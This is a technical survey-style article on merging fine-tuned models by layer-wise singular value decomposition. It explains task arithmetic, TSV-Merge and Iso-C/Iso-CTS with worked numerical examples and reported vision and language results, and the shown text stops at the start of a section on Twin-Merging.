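# Separating common and task-specific parameters by layer-wise singular value decomposition when merging language models

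## Model merging and the singular value decomposition of a layer update

Model merging combines the weights of several neural networks arithmetically to make one network, with little or no further training. The networks are usually copies of one pre-trained model, the base model, each fine-tuned (trained further on a narrower dataset) for a different purpose, such as writing code or declining dangerous requests. Each fine-tuned copy is called an expert. One family of merging methods handles each weight matrix separately. These methods use the singular value decomposition (SVD) to break each expert's change to the matrix into ranked components, then use those components to separate what the experts have in common from what is specific to one of them.

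The obvious alternative to merging is to pool all the data and train a single model on it. Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, note that this training is expensive, needs every dataset at the same time, and takes substantial work to find a data mixture that helps all the tasks. Sometimes the data cannot be pooled at all. In healthcare, for example, privacy rules can restrict access to the training data even when the model trained on it is public (Davari and Belilovsky, 2023, *Model Breadcrumbs*). Running all the experts side by side avoids pooling the data but multiplies the computation, while a merged model takes no more computation to run than one expert (Song and Zheng, 2026, *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*). Merging is common among hobbyists and small teams. Crisostomi (2026), in the doctoral thesis *Model Merging*, reports that roughly 30 percent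 of the models on the Open LLM leaderboard of the model-sharing site Hugging Face are merged.

### Task vectors, task arithmetic and interference

The bookkeeping that most merging methods use comes from Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. An expert's task vector τ is all of its weights minus all of the base model's weights, entry by entry. Task arithmetic adds the scaled sum of several task vectors to the base:

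θ_merged = θ_base + λ (τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τ_T)

Here θ stands for a full set of weights, T is the number of experts, and λ is a single number that the user picks by trying values on held-out data.

Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP, a family of image models, on each of eight datasets ranging from satellite photographs to traffic signs. Merges of two of these experts kept 98.9 percent of the experts' accuracy on average, and the best merge of all eight kept 91.2 percent. They also fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting task vector from the base model. This reduced the share of toxic outputs from 4.8 to 0.8 percent, with little damage to ordinary text prediction.

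Merging works largely because the models share a base. Reordering the hidden units of a layer leaves a network's output unchanged, so two networks trained from different random starts can compute the same function with their units in different orders, and averaging their weights mixes unrelated units. Fine-tuning from one base keeps the units in place and changes the weights only a little. Song and Zheng give a bound that shows why small changes help. If a loss function has curvature of at most c, the loss at the midpoint of two models exceeds the average of their two losses by at most (c/8)‖θ₁ − θ₂‖². The bound concerns a single loss, so it is less useful for experts on different tasks, each of which may do badly on the other's data. Crisostomi gives a more direct argument for that case. After one pass of gradient descent over a task's full dataset, the task vector is exactly the negative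 gradient of the task's loss times the learning rate, so summing task vectors amounts to one step of joint training. After more passes, the sum differs from the joint training update by an amount on the order of the squared learning rate.

Adding experts' updates together causes interference, a loss in one expert's ability due to the other experts' updates. This loss can be large. In tests by Yadav and colleagues on the language model T5-large, separate experts averaged 88.8, one model trained jointly on all the tasks reached 88.1, and task arithmetic reached 73.3. For the image model ViT-L/14, the corresponding figures were 94.2, 93.5 and 84.5.

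*Localizing Task Information for Improved Model Merging and Compression* (2024) argues that the abilities missing from a merged model are obscured rather than destroyed. It uses a mask for each task to select a subset of the summed weights, which recovers more than 99 percent of single-task accuracy. However, the masks depend on the individual task vectors, so some of the recovered accuracy may come from the masks rather than the summed weights.

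### The pieces of a layer update

Most of the numbers in a task vector belong to weight matrices. Each transformer block in a language model has four such matrices in its attention part and usually two or three in its feed-forward part. Each matrix multiplies an incoming vector of activations to produce an outgoing one. A layer update, written ΔW, is the part of the task vector that belongs to one of these matrices, kept as a matrix. Some papers, including *Superpose Singular Features for Model Merging* (Qiu, Wu and Yao, 2025), call it a task matrix. For an incoming vector x, the expert's layer produces the base layer's output plus ΔW x.

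The SVD writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0

The v's are vectors of length one at right angles to each other, and so are the u's. Each piece maps an input x to σ(v·x)u. The product v·x measures how much x contains of the right singular vector v, which is the piece's input pattern. The singular value σ scales that amount, and the piece outputs the scaled amount of the left singular vector u, its output pattern. Each piece is a singular direction and has rank one, meaning that all its outputs lie along a single line.

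Truncation keeps the k directions with the largest singular values and drops the rest. By the Eckart–Young theorem of 1936, no other matrix of rank k or less is closer to ΔW, measured by the sum of squared differences between entries. The theorem applies to a single matrix, and *AdaRank* (2025) points out that the guarantee need not carry over to a merge, where a direction also affects the other tasks.

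The energy of a matrix is the sum of its squared singular values, which equals the sum of its squared entries. The squared error of a truncation is therefore the energy of the directions it drops. Effective rank is a count of the directions that matter in practice, and definitions differ. One counts the directions needed to reach a fixed share of the energy, such as 90 percent. Another scales the singular values to sum to one and takes the exponential of their entropy, which gives k for k directions with equal singular values and less than k if the values are unequal.

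All of this applies only to matrices. *GRAM* (2026) averages the biases and normalization gains in its experiments with full fine-tuning, while Qiu and colleagues combine the biases and embeddings by task arithmetic.

### Two experts with three directions

For example, a layer might have three inputs and three outputs. Expert A's update is diag(3, 2, 0), the matrix with 3, 2 and 0 down its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and expert B's is diag(3, 0, 1). The singular directions are the coordinate axes. Both updates have singular value 3 along direction 1, while only A's acts along direction 2 and only B's along direction 3. Task arithmetic with λ = 1 gives diag(6, 2, 1).

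| Update | Energy | Energy share of directions 1, 2, 3 | Directions needed for 90% of energy | Effective rank by entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = diag(3, 2, 0) | 13 | 69%, 31%, 0% | 2 | 1.96 |
| B = diag(3, 0, 1) | 10 | 90%, 0%, 10% | 1 | 1.75 |
| A + B = diag(6, 2, 1) | 41 | 88%, 10%, 2% | 2 | 2.34 |

The energies of A and B add up to 23, but the energy of their sum is 41. The extra 18 comes entirely from direction 1, where the two updates point the same way. Direction 3 has little of the energy in any row. A 90 percent rule applied to B drops direction 3, which is the only thing that distinguishes B's update from a weaker version of A's.

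Directions that belong to one expert can still interfere with the other. If the merged layer receives the pattern (0, 1, 0), the update adds 2 along direction 2, as A's update did, whereas B's added nothing there. Whether this hurts B's task depends on how often B's inputs contain that pattern, which we cannot tell from the matrices. Unlike the experts in this example, trained experts seldom have exactly the same directions, so every method needs a rule for how close two directions must be to count as common.

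### What element-wise rules do to a matrix

The best-known methods for reducing interference modify individual entries of the task vector. The TIES method of Yadav and colleagues trims each task vector to its largest entries (the top 20 percent by default), chooses the sign with the greater total magnitude at each position, and averages only the entries with that sign. DARE, introduced in *Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023), sets each entry to zero with probability p and multiplies the remaining entries by 1/(1 − p), which keeps the layer's output unchanged on average. Davari and Belilovsky remove the smallest changes in each layer and also the very largest, which they treat as outliers, so they discard some entries that TIES keeps when trimming.

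None of these rules takes account of the pattern an entry forms with the others in its row and column. Diagonal matrices don't show why this matters, because each of their singular directions corresponds to a single entry. This example therefore uses two updates whose directions lie at an angle to the axes. Update P has rows (4, 2) and (2, 1), and update Q has rows (2, −4) and (−4, 8). Each has a single singular direction, which is (2, 1) with size 5 for P and (1, −2) with size 10 for Q. These directions are at right angles, so the updates do not interfere when added. Their plain sum has rows (6, −2) and (−2, 9). It sends (2, 1) to (10, 5), as P does, and (1, −2) to (10, −20), as Q does.

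Sign election still treats the off-diagonal entries 2 and −4 as conflicting and discards the 2. Without the trimming step, TIES gives rows (3, −4) and (−4, 4.5), which sends (2, 1) to (2, −3.5). This is almost at right angles to P's output, and no choice of λ corrects it. If trimming sets the smallest entry of P, the 1, to zero, the matrix has rank two and sends (1, −2) to (0, 2), where P sent it to zero. Random dropping gives the correct update on average, but a merge uses a single draw. At p = 0.9, the standard deviation of each entry is three times the entry itself. In a wide layer many such errors partly cancel, which may be why Yu and colleagues find that larger models tolerate higher drop rates.

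A two-by-two matrix exaggerates the harm that element-wise rules can do by breaking the structure of an update. Yadav and colleagues found that experts performed about as well after their updates were trimmed to a fifth of their entries. TIES also outperformed plain addition, raising the merged T5-large's score from 73.3 to 76.9 and the merged ViT-L/14's from 84.5 to 86.0.

Flattening the matrices into one long vector also makes a popular test of whether experts will merge well unreliable. The test checks whether their task vectors are close to orthogonal. *Model Merging with SVD to Tie the Knots* (2024) gives a counterexample with two weights, one in each layer. The task vectors (1, 1) and (−1, 1) are orthogonal, yet the two networks classify every nonzero number in opposite ways, and no weighted sum of the task vectors works for both. Comparing the updates layer by layer reveals the conflict,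 because the first-layer updates are exact opposites. In the overall dot product, the agreement in the second layer cancels it out.

### Alignment tuning

Most of the results so far come from supervised fine-tuning on labelled examples or demonstrations. Alignment tuning is fine-tuning meant to make a model helpful, honest or harmless, by demonstrations, preference data or reinforcement learning from feedback. (Papers on merging also use "alignment" for the lining-up of subspaces or hidden units, which is unrelated.)

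Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common form of preference training, uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. For each answer, let r be the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the model being trained to its probability under a frozen reference model. The loss on a pair is −log S(β(r_preferred − r_rejected)), where S is the logistic function and β is a constant. The loss depends only on the difference between the two values of r, so training lowers it by making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

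Reinforcement learning for mathematics or tool use can use the same algorithms as reinforcement learning from feedback, but its reward usually comes from a check, such as whether the final answer is correct or a program passes its tests. It is meant to improve the model's competence rather than its conduct, which is the target of alignment tuning. Developers often apply both kinds of training to one model, so a released model trained with reinforcement learning is not necessarily an alignment expert.

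Whether a merging rule works can depend on how the models were trained. Yu and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning usually changed weights by less than 0.002, and DARE still worked when it discarded 90 percent or more of these changes. After continued pre-training, the changes reached about 0.03, and DARE failed.

### What the split takes for granted

Splitting layer updates into common and task-specific parts rests on three assumptions about trained networks, none of which follows from linear algebra.

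Keeping only the largest directions assumes that they matter most for the task. There is good support for this in image classifiers, where Crisostomi kept only 3 percent of the singular directions of ViT-B/32 experts on 20 tasks and lost 1.5 percent of mean accuracy. But energy measures the size of a change to the weights, and the change's effect on the output also depends on v·x, which measures how strongly real inputs match the pattern. A small direction can therefore matter more than a large one if it matches many more inputs. *AdaRank* also added one expert's directions to a model that already contained the other experts' full updates, and found that the top directions tended to help their own task most but also interfered heavily with the others.

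This approach also assumes that overlap between experts means shared knowledge. Ilharco and colleagues found that task vectors are mostly close to orthogonal and overlap most between similar tasks, such as two digit-recognition datasets, which is consistent with this assumption. Crisostomi also interprets overlapping singular vectors as shared features, but treats the overlap as a source of interference, and his method, TSV-Merge, removes it. Experts might also overlap for reasons other than shared knowledge, for instance because both were trained to use the same answer format.

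Finally, what remains after the common part is set aside is either specific to one task or noise, and a method has to separate the two so that it can keep the first and delete the second. For example, direction 3 of expert B holds a tenth of B's energy. It could be all of B's task-specific change or just noise from training, and the SVD gives the same numbers in both cases. The choice is especially difficult for preference-tuned experts, because noise may make up a large part of their updates.

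## Decomposing each expert's update separately and removing overlap

TSV-Merge takes the SVD of each expert's layer updates separately, keeps the largest singular directions, and adjusts them so that different experts' directions no longer overlap. Gargiulo, Crisostomi and colleagues developed it for image classifiers in *Task Singular Vectors*, along with TSV-Compress, which uses the same decomposition to store experts in less space. Neither method needs training data.

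### The procedure

For one weight matrix and T experts, the steps are:

1. Compute the SVD of each expert's layer update, ΔWᵢ = UᵢΣᵢVᵢᵀ. The columns of Uᵢ are the output patterns, the columns of Vᵢ are the input patterns, and Σᵢ has the singular values on its diagonal.
2. Keep the largest 1/T of each expert's singular directions. With eight experts, a 768 × 768 matrix keeps 96 directions from each.
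3. Put the experts' patterns side by side, U = [U₁ | U₂ | … | U_T] and V = [V₁ | V₂ | … | V_T], and put all the singular values on the diagonal of one large matrix Σ. The product UΣVᵀ is still just the sum of the truncated updates.
4. Replace U with the nearest matrix U⊥ whose columns all have length one and are at right angles to each other. Do the same for V.
5. Multiply the parts back together, M = U⊥ΣV⊥ᵀ.
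6. Add the result to the base model's matrix, W_merged = W_base + αM.

Biases and other parameters that are not matrices go through ordinary task arithmetic.

Step 4 is known as the orthogonal Procrustes problem. It finds the U⊥ that minimizes ‖U⊥ − U‖, the square root of the summed squared differences between entries, subject to U⊥ᵀU⊥ = I. A second SVD, U = PDQᵀ, gives the solution U⊥ = PQᵀ, which is U with every singular value set to one. Gargiulo and colleagues show that this equals U(UᵀU)^(−1/2), a transformation that statisticians call whitening. The matrix UᵀU contains the inner products between the output patterns. It has ones on the diagonal and zeros between patterns of the same expert, so any other nonzero entry is an overlap between two experts.

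The truncation in step 2 makes the orthogonalization in step 4 possible. An n-dimensional space holds at most n mutually orthogonal directions, and T experts with n/T directions each fill it exactly. Without truncation, T experts with square n × n matrices would contribute T·n output patterns in total. The Procrustes solution would then be U/√T, and likewise V/√T, so M would be the plain average of the updates, with no overlap removed.

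Gargiulo and colleagues also prove that, for more than four experts, keeping only k directions per expert reduces the total distance that step 4 moves the patterns, provided k is at most n(1 − 2/√T). That limit is 29 percent of n for eight experts and 55 percent for 20, well above the 12.5 and 5 percent that the method keeps. But part of the reduction comes simply from having fewer patterns to move.

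### Two overlapping directions

Suppose expert A's update has the single output direction a = (1, 0) and expert B's has b = (0.6, 0.8). Their inner product is 0.6, so the overlap matrix has rows (1, 0.6) and (0.6, 1). Its eigenvalues are 1.6 and 0.4. Its inverse square root has 1.186 on the diagonal and −0.395 off it, which gives the new directions:

a′ = 1.186a − 0.395b = (0.949, −0.316)

b′ = −0.395a + 1.186b = (0.316, 0.949)

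The original directions were 53 degrees apart, and each has turned 18 degrees away from the other. Gram–Schmidt, the standard way of making vectors orthogonal, would leave a unchanged and turn b by 37 degrees. The total squared change would be 0.40 instead of 0.21, and the result would depend on which expert came first.

Whether the rotation helps depends on the input patterns too. Gargiulo and colleagues measure interference by a score that combines both sides:

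Interference = ‖(UᵀU − I) Σ (VᵀV − I)‖₁

The subscript 1 means the sum of the absolute values of all entries, as Crisostomi specifies. For two rank-one updates, the score is the output overlap times the input overlap times the sum of the two singular values. The table below applies the score to A and B in three cases. "Error" is the distance between the outputs of the merged update and an expert's own update on that expert's input pattern, with α = 1.

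| Input overlap | Singular values of A, B | Interference score | Error of plain sum for A, B | Error after orthogonalization for A, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1, 1 | 0.72 | 0.60, 0.60 | 0, 0 |
| 0.6 | 3, 1 | 1.44 | 0.60, 1.80 | 0.63, 0.63 |
| 0 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0.32, 0.32 |

When the inputs overlap as much as the outputs and the updates are equally large, orthogonalization recovers both experts' outputs exactly. When A's update is three times as large, orthogonalization helps B a great deal and hardly changes A. But when the two input patterns are at right angles, the interference score is zero and the plain sum has no error, while orthogonalization introduces an error of about a third of the output's length. This happens because TSV-Merge processes U and V independently, so it rotates the output directions even when the inputs don't overlap.

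Step 4 also ignores the singular values, so it rotates directions with large singular values as much as those with small ones. *Model Merging in the Essential Subspace* (2026) reuses the step but first weights the directions by importance to better preserve the more important ones.

### Directions that coincide

If a and b are the same vector, the overlap matrix has eigenvalues 2 and 0, so its inverse square root does not exist. PQᵀ still gives an answer, but not a unique one. The new directions are (a + w)/√2 and (a − w)/√2, where w can be any unit vector orthogonal to a, and the numerical routine determines which w is used.

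The experts diag(3, 2, 0) and diag(3, 0, 1) from the earlier example run into this problem. Half of three directions, rounded down, is one, so each expert keeps only direction 1, and the two kept pieces are identical. The merged update sends direction 1 to itself with size 3 instead of the plain sum's 6, which is sensible because the shared change is now counted once rather than twice. But the update also contains a second piece of size 3 whose input and output patterns come from neither expert's kept direction, and the directions that distinguished the experts are gone. This example exaggerates the damage because real matrices have far more than three directions.

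Trained experts rarely share a direction exactly, but nearly identical directions cause a related problem. When two directions have an inner product of 0.99, the smaller eigenvalue is 0.01, and orthogonalization multiplies the difference between them by ten. If that difference is mostly noise from training, the merge turns the noise into a full-sized direction.

Crisostomi's thesis includes a partial safeguard in MASS, an extension that chooses among experts for each input. Before merging, MASS compares the experts' flattened updates by cosine similarity and leaves out any expert too similar to one already selected. It then runs TSV-Merge on the rest. This removes near-duplicate experts, but it can miss a single direction shared by two experts that otherwise differ.

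### The evidence for low rank

TSV-Compress uses the truncation without the orthogonalization. It stores the largest 1/T of each expert's directions and, at run time, adds back only the directions of the expert for the current task. Gargiulo and colleagues tried it on three sizes of the CLIP image model with 8, 14 and 20 tasks. In all nine settings, the compressed experts kept between 99.1 and 99.9 percent of the original experts' accuracy.

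The main reported result is compression to 10 percent of the original size. Storing k directions of an n × n matrix takes k(2n + 1) numbers, or about 2k/n of the full matrix, so 10 percent means keeping 5 percent of the directions, as the method does with 20 tasks. With eight tasks, each compressed update would take up about a quarter of its original size. The combined size of the compressed updates stays at roughly twice that of the base model, however many experts there are.

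Like the Eckart–Young theorem, these results concern each expert on its own, not a merge.

### Merging results on vision tasks

The merging tests used the same models and tasks. The table gives mean accuracy in percent for the smallest and largest of the three models.

| Model | Tasks | Base model | Task arithmetic | TSV-Merge | Separate experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 8 | 48.3 | 70.8 | 85.9 | 92.8 |
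| ViT-B/32 | 14 | 57.2 | 65.3 | 80.1 | 90.9 |
| ViT-B/32 | 20 | 56.1 | 60.5 | 77.1 | 91.4 |
| ViT-L/14 | 8 | 64.7 | 84.9 | 93.0 | 95.8 |
| ViT-L/14 | 14 | 68.2 | 79.4 | 89.2 | 94.3 |
| ViT-L/14 | 20 | 65.2 | 74.0 | 87.7 | 94.7 |

On 20 tasks, TSV-Merge improves ViT-B/32 by 21 points over the base model, while task arithmetic improves it by only about 4. But Crisostomi acknowledges that such tests assume the task is known at run time. Each image goes to the classification head for its own dataset, so the merged model never has to distinguish traffic signs from handwritten digits.

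An ablation on ViT-B/32 tested the two main steps, truncation and orthogonalization, separately and together. The scores are normalized accuracy, which is the merged model's accuracy as a percentage of the separate expert's, averaged over tasks. With eight tasks, task arithmetic scored 76.5, truncation alone 75.2, orthogonalization alone 82.6, and both steps together 92.3. With 20 tasks, the four scores were 66.8, 66.3, 69.9 and 84.3. Most of the benefit therefore comes from combining the steps. For a square matrix, orthogonalization at full rank only averages the updates, so the gain from orthogonalization alone presumably comes from the rectangular matrices or from changes in scale.

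The method also hardly needs tuning, unlike task arithmetic. Gargiulo and colleagues tried ten values of α in 17 merges of eight tasks each, and α = 1 never scored more than one point below the best value.

The evidence for the interference score is weaker. Gargiulo and colleagues find that TSV-Merge has less interference and higher accuracy than task arithmetic on all three sets of tasks. But orthogonalization brings the score to zero by construction, so the comparison shows only that TSV-Merge is the better method. A more direct test would check whether groups of experts with higher scores lose more accuracy under the same merging rule.

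### A mathematics update in a language model

Li, Du and colleagues (2025) applied the truncation to language models in *Multi-objective Large Language Model Alignment with Hierarchical Experts*. Their system chooses among compressed experts based on a user's preferences, and they describe the compression in detail for a mathematics expert.

In one experiment, the researchers subtracted the weights of Llama-2-7B-Chat from those of a mathematics model of the same size. They set the smallest 40 percent of the differences to zero, took the SVD of what remained, kept the 128 largest directions of each matrix, and multiplied the result by 1.9. Adding this to the chat model raised its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from about 26 to about 68 percent, with a margin of 4 points on each figure. In another comparison in the paper, the compressed expert scored 66.3 percent and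 the full mathematics model scored 70.6. The 128 directions are about 3 percent of the 4,096 in each matrix, but they provide about nine tenths of the full model's improvement over the chat model.

It's hard to tell how much of this is due to the 128 directions themselves. The pruning comes before the SVD, and removing individual entries can change the matrix's singular directions. Li and colleagues do not report a run without the pruning. The rescaling is a bigger problem. A truncated matrix is closest to the original at a scale of 1, so multiplying it by 1.9 moves it further from the pruned update. Nearly doubling the remaining directions may make up for skills lost with the discarded ones, or the chat model may benefit from a larger mathematics update. Li and colleagues also chose the factor "based on test results", which makes the 68 percent somewhat optimistic, and they give no score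 for a factor of 1.

The subtraction yields a proper task vector only if the mathematics model was fine-tuned from the chat model, which is uncertain. If it started from the original Llama 2 instead, the difference would also contain a reversal of the chat tuning.

Other experts in the paper needed different numbers of directions. With 256 directions, a programming expert scored 16.7 percent on a coding benchmark, down from 17.1 percent. Mathematics performance got noticeably worse below 128, whereas 128 was enough for experts in helpfulness and humour. TSV-Merge gives every expert an equal share of directions, which depends only on the number of experts. For a matrix of this size, it would keep 2,048 directions from each of two experts, but only 204 from each of 20. Gargiulo and colleagues suggest, as future work, choosing the rank separately for each task.

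Li and colleagues did not orthogonalize the experts, so their results do not test the removal of overlap. *Orthogonal Model Merging* (2026) runs the full TSV-Merge on language experts fine-tuned from Llama-3.2-3B. TSV-Merge averaged 41.5 percent over five tasks. The highest average in the comparison, 42.1 percent, came from combining TSV-Merge with the paper's own procedure, which suggests that orthogonalization did not harm these experts much.

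### Treating all overlap as interference

Every direction TSV-Merge keeps belongs to one expert throughout, even where the experts overlap because they learned the same useful thing, so the method does not identify a common part. Iso-CTS, by contrast, extracts an explicit common subspace from the summed updates.

There is a reasonable argument for removing overlap. Joint training can adjust a shared direction to suit every task, but separately trained experts have not had this adjustment, so their changes along that direction may be too large when added or may oppose each other. The vision results support removing overlap as a practical rule.

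Gargiulo and colleagues find that the interference score is highest in the first layers of ViT-B/32 and falls in the deeper ones, and they attribute this to early layers capturing features common to all the tasks. If they are right, however, the method makes its largest corrections where the experts have most in common. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) describes the overlap as redundancy, which would make its removal harmless. That description fits identical updates, since the merge keeps one copy, but it fits partial overlap less well because the merge changes both experts' directions.

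Another method of removing overlap shows that success in vision may not carry over to language. *Joint Null-Space Projection for Data-Free Model Merging* (2026) removes overlapping directions with a projection, which improves accuracy in vision. But on eight experts fine-tuned from the language model RoBERTa-large, it scored 31.4, against 59.7 for task arithmetic. The language experts overlapped less than the vision experts, with a mean squared overlap of 0.142 compared with 0.179 for ViT-B/16. The merge also kept more of the updates' total size, 42.7 percent compared with 30.4 percent.

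The removed directions may carry structure that every language task needs, an explanation the paper offers but does not test. Scale may also explain the gap, because the projection method added its merged update at full strength, while task arithmetic used a factor of 0.2. Repeating the projection merge at several smaller factors would show how much of the gap is due to scale.

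## Taking the common part from the summed updates

*No Task Left Behind* (Marczak, Magistri and colleagues, 2025) introduced Iso-C and Iso-CTS, which, unlike TSV-Merge, extract a common part from the sum of the experts' updates. Iso-C uses only the singular directions of the sum. Iso-CTS keeps the directions with the largest singular values as the common subspace and replaces the rest with directions from individual experts.

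### Iso-C gives every direction the same size

For one weight matrix, Iso-C adds up the experts' layer updates, takes the SVD of the sum, UΣVᵀ, and replaces every singular value with the mean:

σ̄ = (σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σ_r) / r

ΔW_Iso-C = σ̄UVᵀ

Here r is the number of singular directions. The user scales the result by a strength α, chosen on held-out data, and adds it to the base matrix. Iso-C needs one SVD per matrix regardless of the number of experts, while TSV-Merge needs one per expert plus two more.

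In the running example, A = diag(3, 2, 0) and B = diag(3, 0, 1) add up to diag(6, 2, 1), which Iso-C turns into diag(3, 3, 3). Direction 1 is twice as large in the sum as in either expert, and *When Shared Knowledge Hurts* (2026) finds the same inflation in other merging methods. With task arithmetic, setting λ to 0.5 brings direction 1 back to 3 but also halves direction 3, the only direction specific to B. Iso-C's flattening helps a weak task like B because it reduces direction 1 to 3 while raising direction 3 from 1 to 3, which increases direction 3's share of the energy from 2 percent to a third.

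Direction 3 is now three times as large as in B's own update, so if it is noise from training, the merge has multiplied its energy by nine. More generally, when a square matrix has no zero singular values, its flattened version adds an output of length σ̄ for every input of length one, including inputs that the experts' updates hardly affected.

In image models, the small directions seem to have little effect on performance. Marczak and colleagues rebuilt the flattened update of ViT-B/16 from only its first k directions, ordered by their original singular values. Adding the first few quickly improved performance on several tasks, while the last ones contributed very little. But flattening the updates of single experts lowered average performance by 3.3 percent, so the researchers attribute the success of Iso-C to correcting a distortion that summing creates.

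*ACE-Merging* (2026) uses a more limited correction. In very mixed sets of experts, the top 5 percent of singular values in its preliminary merge can hold more than 99 percent of the energy. The method replaces only the k largest values with their mean, so it does not raise the smallest values to the size of the largest.

### Iso-CTS reserves directions for each expert

Iso-C still takes its directions from the sum, where an expert with a small update has little influence. Marczak and colleagues explain this through the first output pattern of the sum, which is the unit vector u that maximizes

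‖(Σₜ ΔWₜ)ᵀu‖² = Σₜ ‖ΔWₜᵀu‖² + the cross terms between different experts

A small update adds little to either part. If its directions are also at right angles to those of the other experts, the top directions may miss it altogether, and this becomes more likely as the number and variety of tasks grow. Iso-CTS therefore reserves some directions for each of the T experts:

1. Add the experts' updates, take the SVD of the sum, and keep its k largest directions. These form the common subspace, with output patterns U_k.
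2. Remove from each expert's update everything it outputs within the common subspace, R = ΔWₜ − U_kU_kᵀΔWₜ.
3. Take the SVD of each remainder R and keep its largest (r − k)/T directions. These form that expert's task-specific subspace.
4. Combine all the selected directions and orthogonalize their output and input patterns as in TSV-Merge.
5. Give every direction the mean of the selected singular values, multiply the parts back together, and add the result to the base matrix at strength α.

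With k = 1, the method correctly identifies direction 1 in the running example as common, direction 2 as specific to A and direction 3 as specific to B. The selected singular values are 6, 2 and 1, so the merged update is again diag(3, 3, 3). The two methods differ only when the sum's smaller directions are not the ones important for the experts' tasks.

The default for k is 80 percent of r. In a 768 × 768 matrix, that makes 614 directions common and leaves about seven for each of 20 experts. Marczak and colleagues tested different values of k when merging 20 ViT-B/16 experts. Every split between the two extremes beat Iso-C, the case k = r, which scored 2.8 points below the best split. Accuracy stayed within half a point of the best for k between 50 and 90 percent of r. This makes the method easy to use, but it also means we can't use accuracy to determine where the common part ends. The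 gain seems to come from reserving a few directions for each expert, and it hardly matters whether the other directions are truly shared.

The projection in step 2 guarantees only that the remainder's output patterns are orthogonal to the common subspace, although Marczak and colleagues claim this for its input patterns too. If an expert maps a common input pattern to an output orthogonal to the common ones, the projection leaves that component unchanged, and step 4 receives the same input pattern twice. Orthogonalization then has to rotate the common pattern or fill the missing direction with an arbitrary one, as it does when two experts' directions coincide in TSV-Merge.

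### The subspace alignment ratio

To explain why some tasks survive a merge better than others, Marczak and colleagues measure how much of an expert's update lies within the main output directions of the merged update. Their subspace alignment ratio is

SAR = ‖ΠΔWₜ‖ / ‖ΔWₜ‖

where the norms are square roots of energies and Π projects onto the top output patterns of the merged update. The number of patterns is the smallest that leaves out no more than 0.25 percent of the merged update's energy. A ratio of 0.8 means that 64 percent of the expert's energy lies in those directions.

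For task arithmetic on ViT-B/16, the ratio averaged over layers ranged from 0.75 to 0.87 across tasks. Its correlation with performance was 0.94, with performance measured as the merged model's improvement over the base model divided by the separate expert's improvement. Cosine similarity between an expert's flattened task vector and the merged one showed no clear correlation with performance. The best-aligned tasks came in groups, such as two satellite-image datasets, or datasets of handwritten digits, house numbers and traffic signs.

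That correlation is high, but it comes from few tasks, and similar tasks might merge well for reasons other than the geometry of the top directions. The ratio is less informative for comparing Iso-C with task arithmetic. Once Iso-C makes all the singular values equal, the 0.25 percent rule keeps 767 of the 768 output patterns in a 768 × 768 matrix, and even a random update would score above 0.999. Marczak and colleagues prove that flattening the singular values can't lower the ratio. The better evidence is that accuracy rose on every task as they gradually moved the singular values from those of the sum to their mean.

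### Results in vision and language

The main vision tests used the same tasks and model sizes as those of TSV-Merge. The table gives mean accuracy in percent.

| Model | Tasks | Task arithmetic | TSV-Merge | Iso-C | Iso-CTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 8 | 70.8 | 85.9 | 86.3 | 86.2 |
| ViT-B/32 | 20 | 60.5 | 77.1 | 75.5 | 78.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | 8 | 75.4 | 89.0 | 90.6 | 91.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | 20 | 65.8 | 80.6 | 79.6 | 82.4 |
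| ViT-L/14 | 8 | 84.9 | 93.0 | 94.2 | 94.7 |
| ViT-L/14 | 20 | 74.0 | 87.7 | 87.6 | 90.1 |

The reserved directions add at most half a point with eight tasks, but between 2.5 and 2.8 points with 20. Without them, Iso-C does no better than TSV-Merge on 20 tasks. This fits the explanation that weak experts drop out of the sum as the number of tasks grows.

Marczak and colleagues also merged eight image experts trained with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer resources because each layer update is the product of two thin matrices. Iso-CTS kept 75.0 percent of the experts' accuracy on ViT-B/32 and 89.6 percent on ViT-L/14, while the best competing method kept 68.0 and 78.2 percent. *PACT* (2026) reports lower figures for Iso-CTS on this benchmark, 73.7 and 85.3 percent, but these are still well above the competing method's.

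The original language tests used T5-Large-LM-Adapt, a variant of T5-large. On a set of eight tasks, separate experts averaged 80.7 percent, task arithmetic 63.8, Iso-C 75.6 and Iso-CTS 75.2. On a set of seven tasks, the scores were 85.9, 69.2, 83.3 and 82.8 in the same order. Flattening worked well, but adding the task-specific part made the results slightly worse. Marczak and colleagues suggest that the common subspace already contained every direction these tasks needed.

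Iso-C did much worse on larger language models. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* merged random selections from 12 public fine-tuned models for each of four Llama and Qwen base models, and compared the merges with the base models on 16 benchmarks. Iso-C merges of two models scored 0.47 points below the base on average, and merges of all 12 scored 5.36 points below. Task arithmetic with all 12 scored 1.02 points above the base. The study suggests that methods like Iso-C depend on experts with clearly separate tasks, and a smaller test supports this. Combining three mathematics and three medical experts of Qwen3-8B caused almost no loss under any method, though Iso-C had a larger loss on Qwen3-4B.

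Scale probably explains part of the 5-point loss. The study's task arithmetic averaged the updates instead of adding them, and its merged models generally stayed within a distance of 50 from the base weights. Iso-C's merged models were often 100 to 300 away, and further for the two 8B models. Flattening can't increase the energy of an update, because rσ̄² is at most the sum of the squared singular values, so Iso-C must have started from something larger than the average, presumably the plain sum. When the researchers turned off averaging for task arithmetic, its accuracy also fell quickly as the scale increased. They fixed Iso-C's scale at 1, whereas Marczak and colleagues tuned α and found that the best value for ViT-B/16 fell from 1.4 with eight tasks to 0.8 with 20. A fair comparison would tune the scale of both methods.

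### Twin-Merging

An earlier method also used a shared and an exclusive part. Lu, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Twin-Merging*, first combine all the experts by task arithmetic and call the result the shared expert, θ_shared. They then subtract it from each expert and compress the difference by truncated SVD:

vₜ = SVD_r(θₜ − θ_shared)

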